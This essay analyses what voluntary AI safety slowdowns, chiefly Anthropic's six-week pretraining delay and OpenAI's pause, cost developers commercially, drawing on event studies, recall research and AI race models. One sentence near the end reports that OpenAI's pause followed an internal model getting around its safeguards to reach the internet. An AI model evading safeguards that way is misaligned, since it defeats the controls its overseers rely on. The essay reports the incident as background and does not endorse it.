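Axios reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that its product teams had stopped developing new features. That halt was the clearest sign of a commercial cost in September. Each team had to meet set security standards before it could return to its old job. Nolan thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were now competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left for a more capable model.

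Neither company has a share price, so the nearest evidence comes from their suppliers. Yicai, which published Zheng's article, covered OpenAI's pause on 19 August and reported on 25 August that Nvidia had fallen for seven sessions in a row. But the decline had begun around 14 August, before that coverage. Nvidia's shares rose 8.74% on 27 August after it forecast revenue growth of about 70% for its 2028 financial year, and the rise brought its value to $5.49 trillion. It was worth $5.55 trillion on 4 September, three days after Anthropic's disclosure.

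Anthropic's pause therefore did no visible lasting damage to Nvidia in the first few days. This is only weak evidence that chip investors can ignore a short slowdown at one company, because the pauses affected only part of each company's training and investors learned of Anthropic's pause when it was nearly over.

### When the government restricted Mythos

An episode in June fits the idea less well. Gavin and Nguyen report in *AI's most explosive hardware trades are hitting a wall* that the US government restricted exports of Mythos because it worried the model could easily be hacked. Shares in makers of memory chips and optical equipment fell on a Friday that month, and Wedbush analyst Matt Bryson thought uncertainty over the release of frontier models might be one reason.

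Although the restrictions applied to one developer, Bryson feared they would hurt the whole technology sector. He reasoned that if companies release models late, customers will use them less and developers will need fewer chips to run them. This also follows from Bernstein's point about where demand comes from. A delay to pretraining does not immediately reduce usage or the number of chips needed to run models.

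In June, investors also had to consider whether the government would impose similar restrictions on other companies. Anthropic could not lift the legal restrictions itself, whereas it could end its six-week delay whenever it liked. The market's reaction in June is therefore weak evidence of how investors treat a company that chooses to wait.

### Mythos and the $965 billion valuation

Before Anthropic's shares were listed, the best evidence of its value came from funding rounds, in which private investors negotiate a price for new shares. In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it to find and fix security flaws. The restriction was still in place on 5 June, when Buntz (2026) reported in *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* that Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which included the new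 money.

The investors in that round knew that Anthropic was holding back its most powerful model and still paid a price that made it one of the world's most valuable companies, so they evidently did not think the restriction had ruined the company.

However, investors would have had good reason to pay a high price whatever Anthropic did with Mythos. The company's annualised revenue had grown from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $47 billion in late May, mainly because of business customers and its programming tool, Claude Code. It also expected its first profitable quarter.

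Growth that fast could conceal a large penalty. If the restriction lowered Anthropic's valuation by a tenth, from $1.07 trillion, the loss would be about $107 billion. Investors were paying roughly $20 for each dollar of annualised revenue, so Anthropic could make up the loss by adding a little over $5 billion of annualised revenue, which took it three weeks on average.

To isolate the effect of the restriction, a researcher would need to compare what the same investors would have paid just before and just after they learned of it. A funding round gives only one price, months later, after the company has signed new customers, released other models and negotiated the deal. That price also leaves out investors who disliked the restriction and stayed away, whereas on a stock market they could have lowered the price by selling their shares.

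Restricting Mythos may have raised Anthropic's valuation. Anthropic probably lost sales by withholding the model, but it gained publicity and a reputation for having something too powerful to release. Buntz called Mythos one of the most hyped models in recent memory. Anthropic charged Glasswing members five times as much for it as for Claude Opus, though it had also promised up to $100 million in free usage to support the project.

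### Safety delays and technical delays at other companies

Publicly traded developers have also delayed AI products, though usually because the products did not work well enough. In May 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta's shares fell by more than 2% that day. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini model from generating images of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones, and Alphabet's shares fell by more than 4% the following Monday.

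These falls are poor guides to the cost of a voluntary slowdown. When a delay is technical, investors learn that the company's engineers are having trouble, and they may expect less of all its later models. The share price then falls for that reason as well as for the lost time. A company that delays for safety could have gone ahead, so investors have less reason to doubt its engineers. They may still worry that its security is weak or that it will hold itself back again.

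Investors can't always tell a safety delay from an ordinary one, because a company with a disappointing model would rather say that it is being careful. In November Anthropic had no poor results from a full training run to hide, though it might have been short of computing power or undecided about the design. It also moved more than 100 technical employees, which makes the safety explanation more believable because that would be an expensive way to disguise an ordinary delay.

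Microsoft's Recall is a closer match among listed companies. This Windows feature regularly takes screenshots so that AI can search them later. In June 2024, after security researchers had shown how easily an intruder could read the stored data, Microsoft withdrew Recall from its new computers a few days before they launched. The feature did not reach the general public until April 2025. Microsoft's shares barely moved the day after the withdrawal, but Recall was a minor feature for a company that earns most of its money elsewhere, so investors could have disliked the delay without having a reason to sell.

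## Studies of product delays and safety recalls in other industries

Shareholders usually lose money when a company announces that a product will be late. *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* (Hendricks and Singhal, 1997), the best-known study, covers 101 companies that missed promised launch dates. The average abnormal return was −5.25%, a loss of $119.3 million per company in 1991 dollars. A 5.25% fall would have reduced Anthropic's value by about $65 billion.

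The companies announced these delays between 1984 and 1991. Hendricks and Singhal measured returns over the day of the announcement and the day before, according to *Intra-Industry Effects of Delayed New Product Introductions* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, 2007), which used a similar method. The earlier day matters because newspapers often print news that traders heard the day before.

Companies lost more if they were small, sold few kinds of product or worked in a highly competitive industry, where customers could easily buy from someone else. Anthropic's large size may offer it little protection. Hendricks and Singhal thought large companies lost less because they sold many different products, but Anthropic sells only AI. It also competes with several close rivals.

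They also found some evidence that companies did better if they said how long the delay would last. Anthropic announced a minimum of six weeks but no end date, so it removed only part of the uncertainty.

### Larger samples and later profits

Chen and colleagues collected 324 delays that 200 American-listed companies announced between 1989 and 1997. The average abnormal return was −11.40%, more than twice the earlier loss, but a minority of very large losses pulled it down, and the median was only −4.06%. More than a quarter of the delays were at pharmaceutical companies, where a delay can mean the product may never be approved. For example, shares in the biotechnology company Centocor fell 41% in a day when it announced that regulators lacked the data to approve its drug for septic shock. The median is therefore a better guide to Anthropic's case than the average.

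Large companies seem to lose much less. *Stock Market Reaction to Preannouncements and New Product Introduction Delays* examined 195 delays at S&P 500 companies and found an average loss of 0.98% over three days.

*Event studies on the market value effects of new product introduction delays* (Mitchell, 2023) also covers Boeing's 787 Dreamliner. The first delay, in 2007, hurt the share price more than a further delay in 2009. That fits Wedbush analyst Arounian's view that investors had already allowed for short delays at Anthropic. Boeing's suppliers also lost value, even those not directly involved in the aircraft. Shares in Anthropic's suppliers rose on 30 November, but so did many other AI shares.

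Hendricks and Singhal (2008) studied 450 companies in *The Effect of Product Introduction Delays on Operating Performance* to see whether delays also hurt profits. Over the three years around the announcement, the median abnormal decline in return on assets (profit divided by the value of what a company owns) was 2.70% to 3.44%, depending on the method. Sales relative to assets fell by 5.92% to 10.99%. Companies with worse share-price reactions also tended to have worse profits, so investors appear to have been roughly right about which delays would be costly. A Georgia Tech summary of the research, *Profits Crash When Firms Delay Product Launches*, puts the average loss of shareholder value at about 12%.

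| Study | Delays or companies | Period | Window | Average abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendricks and Singhal, 1997 | 101 companies | 1984–1991 | Two days | −5.25% |
| Chen and colleagues | 324 delays | 1989–1997 | Two days | −11.40% |
| Hendricks and Singhal, 2008 | 450 companies | 1987–2003 | | About −12% |
| *Stock Market Reaction* | 195 delays, S&P 500 | | Three days | −0.98% |

The delays may not have caused the fall in profits. A badly run company may both miss its launch dates and earn less, and Georgia Tech lists poor management, weak coordination and resource shortages among the reasons for delays.

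### Lost time and lost confidence

The share-price losses are larger than lost time alone would explain. In Chen and colleagues' sample, the median delay was three months among the 73 announcements that gave an estimate. If all of a company's profits arrived three months late, its value would fall by about 2.4% at a discount rate of 10%. The median loss was 4.06%, even though many of these companies had other products that were not late. Investors must also have expected lost customers or higher costs, or lost some confidence in the company's managers. (The other 251 delays may have been longer, which would narrow the gap.)

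Lost confidence is the part least likely to apply to Anthropic. It had promised no launch date, so nobody could conclude that its engineers had missed one. It had not begun the training run either, though Vinod Singhal told Georgia Tech that delays reduced profits regardless of when they occurred in a product's development. But the companies he studied had all led customers to expect a particular product.

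Lost customers are a more serious possibility. For the six-week delay to reduce Anthropic's value by 5.25%, the average loss in the 1997 study, rivals would have to permanently take about 4% of its future profits. That is conceivable in such a competitive business, but the studies don't show whether it is likely for a delay this short.

### Whether early action signals hidden trouble

Another reason investors may lose confidence in a company that acts early on safety is that they may conclude it has found something serious, since it knows more about its products than they do and acted before anyone complained. Chen, Ganesan and Liu proposed this explanation in 2009 for a surprising result in their event study of American consumer-product recalls.

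*The financial impact of product recall announcements in China* (Zhao, Li and Flynn, 2013) compared proactive recalls, in which a company acts before reports of harm or an order from a regulator, with passive ones. The average abnormal return on the day of the announcement was −0.6% for proactive recalls and +0.38% for passive ones, though the second figure was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Investors appeared to punish the companies that had behaved more responsibly.

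A simple calculation shows how this could happen even if investors have nothing against safety. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that a company has an undisclosed problem that would cost it 30% of its value. They expect a company with such a problem to delay its product 60% of the time, and a company without one to do so 20% of the time. If the company then announces a delay, the chance that it has the problem rises to

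(0.05 × 0.6) ÷ (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 13.6%.

The shares should fall by about 2.6%, before counting any cost of the delay itself. But if healthy companies delay half the time, the chance rises only to 5.9% and the shares should fall by 0.3%. Investors therefore have less reason for alarm when a company known for caution delays a product. This may have helped Anthropic, which had held back models before. Amodei also said that no incident had prompted the decision.

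Zhao and colleagues found the opposite pattern in China. Across 42 recalls by listed companies between 2002 and early 2011, the average abnormal return was −2.21% on the day after the announcement. To compare proactive recalls with passive ones, the researchers divided each abnormal return by the stock's usual volatility. Proactive recalls averaged −0.45 on this scale and passive ones −1.10. The researchers suggested that Chinese investors saw early action as a sign of responsibility and good quality control.

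However, all 19 proactive recalls were in the car industry, and only one car recall was passive. The difference may therefore reflect the products more than the companies' behaviour. Drug recalls, all of them passive, averaged −0.62, close to the −0.52 for cars. Food recalls averaged −1.87, and they included milk powder tainted with melamine, which can kill. Investors would probably have sold those shares no matter how quickly the company had acted.

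Other studies don't settle the question. According to Zhao and colleagues, Davidson and Worrell (1992) found that government-ordered recalls cost shareholders more than voluntary ones, while Rupp (2001) found no such difference. A University of South Carolina summary of research from 2017 reports that companies' stock prices fall more the longer they take to issue a recall. But one of the researchers thought that companies also take longer when the problem is severe, and that severity could explain the larger fall.

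The effects may also change over time. Liu, Shankar and Yun (2017), in *Crisis Management Strategies and the Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*, analysed 280 car recalls from 2005 to 2015 and measured both immediate and long-term returns. Companies that started recalls voluntarily did best in the long term, according to MSI's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value*. If that is right, investors who sell on the day of a proactive recall may be making a mistake, and a one-day event study would count the resulting fall in share price as a cost of acting early.

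These results apply only loosely to Anthropic. A recall reveals a defect in a product that people already own, and the company may have to repair the product or refund its buyers. Anthropic had no defective model to withdraw in November, but investors could still have suspected that its security was worse than they had thought, or that an experiment had alarmed its researchers. The rise in the share price shows only that any such suspicion was too weak to outweigh the day's other news.

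### The cost of going first

Research on car recalls also bears on Anthropic's decision to act before its rivals. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021) describes a study of 3,117 recalls between 1966 and 2013. Nearly three-quarters came in clusters, with one company's recall followed by several from its competitors. The first company in a cluster suffered a stock market penalty up to 67% larger than the penalties for companies that followed, and the first company's penalty grew with the time since the previous cluster.

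A 67% larger penalty is a weaker reason to wait than it sounds, because the amounts are small. Most American studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed found average losses of less than 1%. If a follower lost 0.6%, the larger penalty would be 1.0%.

*Recall Campaign Timing* (Kumar, Steven and Guntuka, 2025) found that the first company to recall its cars had an advantage in sales, although it also found an advantage, with diminishing returns, in recalling later than competitors. Companies that were slow to resolve the problem were worse off. A company's share price and sales can therefore move in different directions, so a fall in one is not enough to establish an overall commercial penalty.

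Anthropic's position resembles that of the first carmaker to announce a recall in a cluster of recalls. Other carmakers often follow because they have defects of their own, but Anthropic's rivals may have nothing to recall. OpenAI and Google could continue training, which would leave Anthropic as the only company to slow down.

### Event studies of AI

Recent event studies of AI have focused on new models and suggest that investors treat progress as good news for companies closely tied to the technology. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) sorted companies by how strongly their shares moved with an AI factor, a measure of how AI-related shares perform. The most exposed companies outperformed the least exposed around releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Chou, Chen and He, in *OpenAI's technological announcements*, found that shares in Taiwanese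 AI companies also outperformed those of similar companies after OpenAI announcements.

A release shows investors what a finished model can do, but they learned almost nothing from Anthropic's announcement about what its next model would be able to do. The delay therefore need not have been bad news, even if releases are good news. The 2026 study also found that AI-exposed shares made an important part of their gains gradually, outside release weeks. Investors evidently learn about progress from many sources, and a six-week delay temporarily removes only one of them.

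*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) looked at news about Anthropic months before the company listed. After one event on 24 February, shares fell most at IT service companies whose revenue would be most threatened by faster modernisation. Trading roughly doubled in both these companies' shares and those of the comparison group. Heavy trading is therefore weak evidence that investors have learned something important about a particular company, which is a reason not to read much into Anthropic's trading volume on 30 November.

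There is less research on AI accidents. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21.04%, but it covers only five companies, so a large loss at one could account for most of the average. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) covers 1,901 AI incidents, but it is about what companies disclose in their securities filings.

There appears to be no event study of voluntary slowdowns by AI developers. One would be hard to do because most of the clear examples come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were private companies at the time.

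Researchers who try to measure investors' reaction to Anthropic's delay will also have trouble choosing a benchmark. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) warns that news about one company can move the shares of its peers. If bad news about Intel lifts its rival AMD, comparing Intel with an index that includes AMD will exaggerate Intel's loss. If Anthropic's rise lifted CoreWeave, however, subtracting CoreWeave's gain would understate Anthropic's.

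### What averages and single cases can show

Averaging across many companies removes much of the noise that makes one day hard to interpret. If one company's stock typically moves 5% over two days for reasons unrelated to a delay, that movement is about as large as the effect Hendricks and Singhal found. Across 101 companies, the unrelated movements would mostly cancel out, leaving an uncertainty of about 0.5% in the average (5% divided by the square root of 101).

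Averaging across announcements removes the effect of other news only if that news is unrelated to the delays. In Chen and colleagues' sample, 68 of the 324 delay announcements coincided with other announcements. If companies tend to announce delays alongside poor results, the average will overstate the loss caused by delays. Averaging also works less well when the companies respond to the same news. Twenty AI delays in one month would provide far fewer than twenty independent tests, because a rally in AI shares would lift all the companies' share prices.

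Researchers used at least 120 days of earlier prices for each stock in these samples. Anthropic won't have a price record that long until about the middle of 2027, so it could not have been included.

But an average is a poor guide to any particular company's return. About 21% of the delays in Chen and colleagues' sample were not followed by a negative abnormal return over the two days, so a rise after a delay is fairly common. Large samples also combine very different delays, such as a drug that regulators doubt and a computer that needs another month of work. Someone who studies a single case can examine the company's reasons, the timing of each price movement and what analysts wrote, and may find that the delay had little to do with the stock's return.

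Without other information about the day, it would be more sensible to expect the next AI delay to bring a loss of around 1%, the average at other large companies, than another gain of 16%.

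## Arguments over whether competition punishes restraint

Anthropic could easily absorb a loss of about 1%, but people who worry about competition in AI fear that a company slowing down alone will lose its place to a less careful rival, so its caution will make nobody safer.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this worry. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

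A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, and they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. The paper works out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams know that their capabilities are 1.2 and 0.9, and that e is 1. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.9. Its rival could match that only by taking no precautions. The leader wins the race, with a 30% chance of success and a 70% chance of disaster.

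If the leader alone raised its safety level to 0.5, its score would drop to 0.7, and the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.2. The leader would have no chance of success, and the risk of disaster would rise to just over 80%.

In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If e were 0.5, the leader in this example could choose 0.6. Its rival could still overtake it by dropping to just under 0.3, but would gain nothing, because a 30% chance of its own success, worth 1, is no better than a 60% chance of the leader's success, worth 0.5 to the rival.

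The danger also depends on how many teams compete and what they know. The table gives the probability of disaster, averaged over all possible capabilities and calculated from the paper's formulas with µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
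| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information raises the risk because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a particular reason to cut corners. More teams usually raise it too, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. In that case, extra competitors make it more likely that a strong team wins, and strong teams have less need to cut corners.

The model leaves out most of what a share price reflects, because its teams have no customers, no revenue before the race ends and no second race. It fits Anthropic's position well only if the first company to reach some level of AI keeps its advantage permanently.

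### Models of slowing down together

A newer paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), models what happens when one company slows down and the others can respond. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. A company that reaches higher capability earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three.

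In Gan's main scenario, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If all the companies followed the same rule on research, this would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from the AI Futures Project. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit. That is still better than the example above, in which the rival responded to caution by taking the lead.

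In Gan's model, half of the prize depends on who arrives first, and each month of delay cuts a company's odds of winning by about 7%. If a company arrived six weeks after two equal rivals, its chance of winning would fall from 33% to 31%, and its expected share of the whole prize would shrink by about 3.4%. If the delay set it back only two or three days, as Lifland estimated for dangerous capabilities, its expected share would shrink by about 0.2%. But Gan chose the 7% figure so that companies in the model would race at the assumed speed, so it isn't evidence of what Anthropic stands to lose.

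Other models suggest that companies may slow down together without a law. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which takes Amodei's September essay as its starting point, describes two companies that continually choose how fast to go. If the risk of disaster is low, they race. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and restraint are both stable, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A public delay could matter a great deal then, because it gives rivals a reason to expect restraint.

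They would also need some way to check that their rivals had slowed down. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), companies facing a high risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't properly observe one another, each holds out in the hope that the others will stop first. Armstrong and colleagues found that information is dangerous, but teams in their model race only once, so they can use what they learn only to decide how many corners to cut. Companies that keep adjusting their speed can also use it to confirm that a rival has slowed down.

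*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game, run by researchers in Brussels, in which pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe choices came from early habits, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, not from a taste for risk alone. If executives behave similarly, a rival may match Anthropic's restraint, but Anthropic may also abandon that restraint once the company starts to fall behind.

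### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that competition can drive companies to neglect safety, but he thinks it can also drive them to take it more seriously, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that others can use them. Its reputation for responsible practices attracts talented people, which gives other companies a reason to adopt the same practices.

Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the media.

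Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that the company delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. He gave this as an early example of the revenue he says Anthropic has given up for its mission. Claude came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, so Anthropic might have been first without the delay. It still became one of the industry's leaders, which shows that a company can lose revenue to a delay and still succeed, though Anthropic might have grown even faster with a head start.

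The hiring argument is more convincing for some practices than for others. A rival loses nothing by copying a published training method, and may end up with a better product. But if it copies a six-week delay, it gives up the chance to gain six weeks on Anthropic, so pressure from job candidates would have to outweigh that loss.

Companies in most industries have incentives to make safe products because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose penalties. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, suggests that these incentives may be too weak in AI, partly because buyers and regulators struggle to judge how safe a system is. The paper therefore treats safety as a problem of cooperation, which is easier when companies trust one another and lose little if a rival fails to reciprocate.

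By their reasoning, the market should reward Anthropic's security work during the delay more than its alignment work. Theft of the weights would hurt the company itself, whereas most of the harm from a badly misaligned model could fall on people who never bought anything from it. Amodei thinks companies' existing liability for carelessness is not enough to cover that gap, so he wants new regulation as well.

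### The critics

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and that this pushes its rivals to join both races. He doesn't think this is worth it, because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate.

Amodei concedes much of this. He writes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, and that the race to the top still works when a company is behind, though less powerfully. The dispute is therefore over how much extra influence Anthropic gains by leading and how much faster AI develops as a result. Amodei measures neither, but he judges that Anthropic's record supports the strategy.

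Mowshowitz likes the hiring story but warns that candidates may name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Its competitors would then overestimate how much recruits care about safety practices. He also questions the claim that Anthropic makes sacrifices, arguing that it sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks company leaders should not set the pace of AI development at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is probably genuine but argues that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first, since he was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

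Karpf is especially doubtful about outside evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit those supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who depend on Anthropic's goodwill, and who earn far less than the staff they work beside, may end up applying for jobs there.

Karpf wrote in September, before Anthropic had delayed anything in response to its own call. The November essay answers part of his criticism, because Amodei now wants a law that would let the government block a model. Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it without anyone's approval, so the delay itself doesn't answer Karpf's criticism.

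Safety campaigners mostly complain that Anthropic is doing too little. Lifland supports much of Amodei's proposed law but wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, and then an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

One reply is that the critics are considering too little of the announcement. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a forum post that shared the passage on the delay, said Anthropic was taking several other costly steps, including moving many researchers to safety work. That is a good argument against calling the delay a gesture, but it doesn't answer Lifland's objection, which is about how much time safety research needs.

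### What each view predicts

Few of these writers made forecasts about Anthropic's business, so most of the predictions in the table are inferences from their arguments.

| View | Share price | Customers | Recruitment | Funding | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lone company loses ground (Armstrong and colleagues, Gan) | Falls, and further for a longer delay | Leave for more capable models | Harder, as researchers prefer the leader | More expensive | Carry on, or slow down only partly |
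| Race to the top (Amodei) | Holds up or rises | Careful buyers are attracted | Easier | Holds up | Copy the practice |
| Incentives depend on what others can observe (Askell and colleagues) | Rises only for safety work that pays | Reward safety they can check | Little change | Follows expected profits | Cooperate if they trust one another |
| Leading speeds up the race (Mowshowitz) | Some cost when the sacrifice is real | Stay while the models are good | Attracts people who say they care about safety | Flows to every leading company | Copy some practices and race harder |
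| Companies can't restrain themselves (Karpf) | Little change, because restraint stops before it hurts | Little change | Evaluators take jobs at the company | Little change | Make promises they can revoke |
| The delay is too small (Lifland) | Little change | Little change | Some safety researchers stay away | Little change | Carry on without an international deal |

Amodei, Karpf and Lifland disagree on nearly all the important points, but none of their arguments implies that a six-week delay should make the shares fall sharply. A rise on 30 November therefore can't show which of them is right. The behaviour of customers, staff and rivals is better evidence for deciding between their views.

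### Customers, staff and investors

Some users were openly hostile. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) takes its title from a reply to Amodei's announcement. The reply's writer hoped Google would crush Anthropic and had enjoyed using its Neon model the week before. Another user told Altman that OpenAI wanted the industry to slow down so that its own models would look less bad. People who post angry replies are not typical customers and may not be customers at all.

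Before Anthropic's listing, Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that the companies' promises to slow down had worried some of their startup customers. This fits the view that customers want the fastest progress available, although worrying about a supplier is much easier than replacing it. Anthropic's sales figures for the next few quarters will be better evidence, particularly if they show how many large customers renewed their contracts.

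Many AI researchers wanted their employers to be able to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, described a July letter in which staff at the leading companies asked for this ability. Amodei and several of his co-founders signed it, and Anthropic endorsed it. Staff who agreed with the letter are unlikely to resign over the delay, though some of those being moved out of model development may prefer their old work.

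Anthropic had already lost people who thought it was too reckless. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Jacob Coxon, a former employee, resigned over safety and spoke at the protest on the day of the listing. Slowing down could help Anthropic keep staff who share these concerns. Its recruiters will learn more from how many candidates accept its offers over the winter.

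The delay has hardly tested Anthropic's access to funding, because it had raised about $120 billion less than two weeks earlier. The company would face a harder test if it needed new money during a long delay.

### OpenAI's response

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an OpenAI statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that companies would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

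OpenAI's statement followed within a day, but it is not a clear example of a race to the top because it continued work that began before anyone outside Anthropic knew of the delay. InfoQ pointed out that OpenAI had published a new safety framework on 18 November and that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a shared measure of AI progress four days later. OpenAI has also influenced Anthropic. Amodei noted in a footnote that OpenAI had been assessing the risks of its internal training and deployment since the summer.

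OpenAI agrees that restraint puts a company at a disadvantage. It said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and it argued for shared rules so that careful companies don't fall behind. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the pause came after an internal model got around its safeguards to reach the internet, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged the disadvantages of slowing down. The companies know their own businesses better than outsiders do, but they also want rules that bind their competitors, which gives them a reason to stress those disadvantages.

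Companies trying to slow down together could use a shared measure to check that everyone is keeping to the limits. The measure would be perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki has already published OpenAI's scores.

The statement does not specify the first limit, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to any that didn't. It also describes a pause that OpenAI had already taken, whereas Anthropic's delay had more than a month left.
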